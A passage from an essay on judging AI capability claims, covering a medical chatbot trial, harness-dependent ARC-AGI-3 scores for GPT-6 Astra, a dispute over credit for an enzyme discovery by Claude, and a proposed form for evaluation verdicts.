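The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. In roughly half, the mistake seemed to come from the user. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion, although the scenario described gallstones. The models also made their own mistakes, such as giving someone an emergency number with too few digits. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), the replies often mixed good recommendations with poor ones, so users had trouble telling which to follow.

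A conversation can therefore fail at several points, and some invented numbers show how the failures combine. Suppose users give a full description in 60 percent of conversations. The model names the right condition 95 percent of the time when it has a full description, and 30 percent of the time when it doesn't. Users then settle on the right condition in half of the cases where the model has named it. Together they get

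$$(0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.3) \times 0.5 = 0.345.$$

A model that never missed a fully described case would raise this only to 36 percent. One that asked enough questions to get a full description 90 percent of the time would raise it to 44 percent. If the replies were clear enough for users to pick out the right condition 90 percent of the time, the figure would be 62 percent. The real proportions may be quite different, but a developer who worked only on improving the score for written cases could easily see almost no change in what patients do.

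Two participants had the same scenario, with a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described the "worst headache ever" to the model and got advice to go to hospital. The other described a "terrible" headache and got advice to lie down in a darkened room. The difference may not be due to wording alone. Doctors treat "the worst headache of my life" as a warning sign of bleeding on the brain, so the first participant had arguably given more information. Random sampling of tokens may also have contributed. But the stiff neck and sensitivity to light should have been enough for the model to send the second participant to hospital too, and patients can't be expected to know which adjective matters.

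### Whose result it is

The two parts of the trial used the same models and scenarios but differed in who wrote the text given to the model. The 34.5 percent therefore measures the performance of a person and a model together, which is the distributed system in Chen and colleagues' scheme.

The models' 94.9 percent score also depended partly on the doctors who wrote the scenarios and decided what to put in them. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says it takes a lot of experience to know which parts of a case to give the bot. The score shows that the models could reach a diagnosis from a good description, but not whether they could get that description themselves.

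Bean asks whether users should have to know which symptoms to mention, or whether the model is partly responsible for asking the right questions. The answer depends on which ability is being claimed for the model. If the claim is that it can name an illness from a complete description, the participant with the stomach pains did not test that claim. If the claim is that it can give medical advice, asking where it hurts is part of the job, and someone who waited for patients to mention the right symptoms would be a bad doctor.

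Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford that evaluates AI, points out that the participants were asking about made-up illnesses. People in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models are also old. OpenAI told the newspaper that it has phased out its model used in the trial, and that its current models are much better on health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. These are the company's own figures. Asking more questions addresses the relevant weakness, but it may not lead to better decisions, and finding out would take another controlled trial.

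### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In the medical trial people supplied the missing piece or failed to. Software can make as much difference, as two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try things, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the test, reports that people can solve all of the games. The score compares how many actions the model needs with how many people needed, so it isn't simply the percentage of games that the model wins. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for two harnesses, in percent:

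| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains from one move to the next. Under the Standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes the record when it gets too long.

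OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could see its past moves and some brief notes, but the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. With retained reasoning and summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent.

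The adapter contains no information about the games, so the 99.9 percent is good evidence that Astra can learn the rules of unfamiliar games of this kind. The lower score doesn't negate that evidence. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with its reasoning switched off in the adapter beat the same model at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The gap is striking, but the article's title goes too far, because a better memory would not have helped a model that couldn't work out the rules.

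Oddly, the table shows that Astra did twice as well under the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging, so some of the difference may also be luck.

OpenAI concluded that Astra "saturates" the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent in a table, and notes in a footnote that Astra ran with two changed settings "to better match real-world performance". The comparison is misleading because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. (TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat.) Sol's 38.3 percent with the changed settings isn't a fair match either, because it comes from the public games, which ARC Prize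 considers harder than the games on which Astra scored 99.9 percent.

ARC Prize concluded that the harnesses measure different things, and its testing policy is now to report their scores separately. The Standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same minimal interface. It also measures whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score indicates the performance a customer can expect from Astra with the features OpenAI built for it.

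The adapter seems fairer on memory for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers also kept their thoughts between moves. With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. However, the preserved reasoning is hidden even from ARC Prize, which makes it harder to learn how Astra did this. Neither score is much evidence of how well Astra would work outside the games. ARC Prize calls the result a milestone but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

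### What an expert puts in

The participants in the medical trial gave the models too little information, but an expert may give a model so much that it's hard to tell which of them did the work.

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 to examine more closely. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a string of short repeats next to the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein. Human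 scientists did the laboratory work. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists have not reviewed the paper.

Anthropic's claim was narrower than "Claude discovered an enzyme". The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, which copies RNA into DNA. Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the larger arrangement around it, with the repeats and the extra protein.

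A few days later Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the new finding matched the team's work. According to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, Mestre said the team had studied the system for four years without publishing and had used Anthropic's models regularly for three. He wanted to know whether Claude had reasoned its way to the result or had been partly influenced by his group's findings. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs, and that its biologists had no access to records of them.

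The match between the two findings is weak evidence that Claude copied, because two groups that look carefully will both find the repeats if they are in the DNA. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Shared mistakes would be better evidence, as they are when a teacher suspects copying. If Mestre's team had once told Claude something false about the system, or used a private name for it, and the agents' notes repeated this, his suspicion would become much stronger. The Finnish study exposed the helpers in the same way, through their pictures. Another test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team first talked to Claude.

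Even if Anthropic is right that nothing leaked, its own biologists still wrote the initial instructions, and "high-level direction" could cover a lot. An instruction to look for anything odd in a database would leave nearly everything to the agents, while an instruction to look beside a particular family of enzymes for repeats like those in CRISPR would contain most of the idea. Judging what Claude contributed would require the exact wording and the record of the other leads, since a search with 950 agents may produce many false alarms for each real find. If something did leak, Claude might still have needed considerable skill to recognise the pattern in raw sequences. Mestre's question is chiefly about credit, and a model that doesn't deserve credit for an idea could still have some claim to understanding it.

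Measuring how much expert guidance adds would be better than arguing about one case. ASI-Bench does this with 60 research tasks, varying the guidance from the full method to only the objective and the data. Unizen AI, a Swedish company promoting its own engine, reports that the average score of 18 model and agent combinations fell from about 51 to 27 points without the guidance. This is a rival's summary of the benchmark's results, so the exact figures need checking. If they are about right, guidance on method accounted for nearly half of the average score those systems achieved with it.

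### Why an exam can license a person

Models of the same generation as those in the medical trial pass medical licensing exams. A person who passes may treat patients after some further steps. Why does the same mark count for less when a model gets it?

An exam samples a small part of what a doctor or lawyer has to do, and examiners infer the rest from what they know about people. Few of their background assumptions are safe for a model:

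| What the examiner assumes | Why it is reasonable for a person | How it can fail for a model |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate has not memorised the questions | Nobody can learn every past paper by heart | The training text may include past papers with answers |
| Someone who can do the hard parts can do the easy ones | People usually learn the easy parts first | A model can diagnose gallstones from a full description and not ask where the pain is |
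| Training has covered what the exam leaves out | Doctors see patients under supervision, and law students meet arguments from real disputes | A model has only the practice its developer arranged |
| The candidate who passed is the one who turns up for work | A person's knowledge changes slowly | A developer can replace the model, or an operator the system prompt, overnight |

The licence also relies on oversight after it is granted. A doctor knows that a regulator can suspend her for carelessness, which gives her a reason to be careful. Her mistakes affect only her own patients, whereas the same fault in a popular model may affect everyone who describes a headache in the same way.

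A model's pass still has value, at least if the questions were new, but it doesn't show that the model can do the rest of a doctor's job. A tester can examine some of that directly with another kind of medical exam, in which an actor plays the patient and reveals a symptom only when the candidate asks about it. A model that passed this exam would have shown that it can take a history. Testers would still need a trial with ordinary patients to find out whether they would understand and follow the model's advice.

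### A form for the verdict

A verdict should have an entry for each thing that could change it:

- the system, with its version, harness and any person who is part of it;
- the subject;
- the frames that the tester tried;
- the cues that the tester excluded, and any that remain;
- the worst case, meaning the lowest score under a reasonable frame and the most harmful single answer;
- the intended users.

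For the medical trial it might read as follows.

| Entry | Medical trial |
|---|---|
| System | GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R as a chatbot, together with a member of the public |
| Subject | Identifying the condition and deciding what to do, in ten scenarios |
| Frames tested | The doctors' full text typed in directly, and free conversation in the participants' own words |
| Cues excluded | Participants did not have the doctors' answers. The doctors' choice of details remained in the full text |
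| Worst case | Under 34.5 percent for conditions and under 44.2 for actions; one person with signs of bleeding on the brain told to lie down |
| Intended users | Adults in Britain, mostly without medical training, asking about invented illnesses |

On this evidence, a member of the public should not expect to reach a better decision with these models than with a search engine, and should not rely on a reassuring answer to rule out an emergency. When a doctor gives them a complete description, the models usually name the condition, but they are unreliable about how urgently the patient needs help. This judgement does not cover the models that have replaced them, or use by a nurse who knows what to type.

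The same form would have prevented the confusion over Astra, because its first entry must name the harness. The form omits the average score because a user can learn little from it about the answer that could hurt them, and because a model's average can stay steady while its individual answers change with the frame. A cautious judge would also add the date, since a developer may withdraw the system within a year.

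### Whether to drop the word

No line of the form contains the word "understand", and some people would say that this is as it should be. A hospital that buys a machine for analysing blood wants to know its error rate and doesn't ask whether the machine understands blood. If a chatbot is a tool, the same should go for it. On this view, the argument about understanding has only delayed more useful questions. Lin gives similar advice about the AI policies of scientific publishers, two of which state that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin would have them ask instead which concrete tasks are at issue and how reliably a particular system performs them under documented conditions. (Lin does not give up the word altogether.)

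This view seems right for cases like the ones already tested. If an assistant has solved 300 puzzles in a row, its error rate on such puzzles is probably below 1 percent, since a system that failed 1 percent of the time would solve all 300 only about one time in twenty. That is enough evidence for a teacher who plans to set puzzles from the same collection.

But the calculation holds only for puzzles drawn in the same way as the 300. A pupil will eventually ask about a fish in a bucket or a drone in a lift, and the error rate can't show whether those puzzles are similar enough. To predict how the assistant will do on them, she needs some idea of why it has succeeded so far, which is also where EQUATION and LOOK-UP differ.

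Unizen AI's engine is a real example of this. By the company's own scoring, it gets about 80 out of 100 on ASI-Bench, more than any of the language models. Its score hardly changes when the guidance is withdrawn, because it doesn't read the guidance. It solves each of the 60 tasks with a mathematical model built for that task. It may well be the most reliable choice for those tasks, but somebody would presumably have to build another model for any new task, and a buyer couldn't learn that from a table of scores.

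ARC Prize found the word "understand" hard to avoid with Astra. Its testers had expected even a successful AI to need far more trial and error than people, but the results were closer to all or nothing. Once a leading model "understands" a game's mechanics (the quotation marks are ARC Prize's), it generally plays about as efficiently as a human. The word has some use here because we can predict from it how the model will play the moves that follow.

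A judge can make these predictions about reliability under new conditions without the word "understands", and little is lost by doing so. It even has some advantage, because "it understands" invites people to assume that a model can do everything else a human who understood could do, which is how exam results mislead. But the judge still has to make the prediction. The homework company could add to its verdict that it expects the assistant to cope with any creature hovering in any closed container, which a physics teacher could check in an afternoon, and that it has no grounds for an opinion about accelerating containers.
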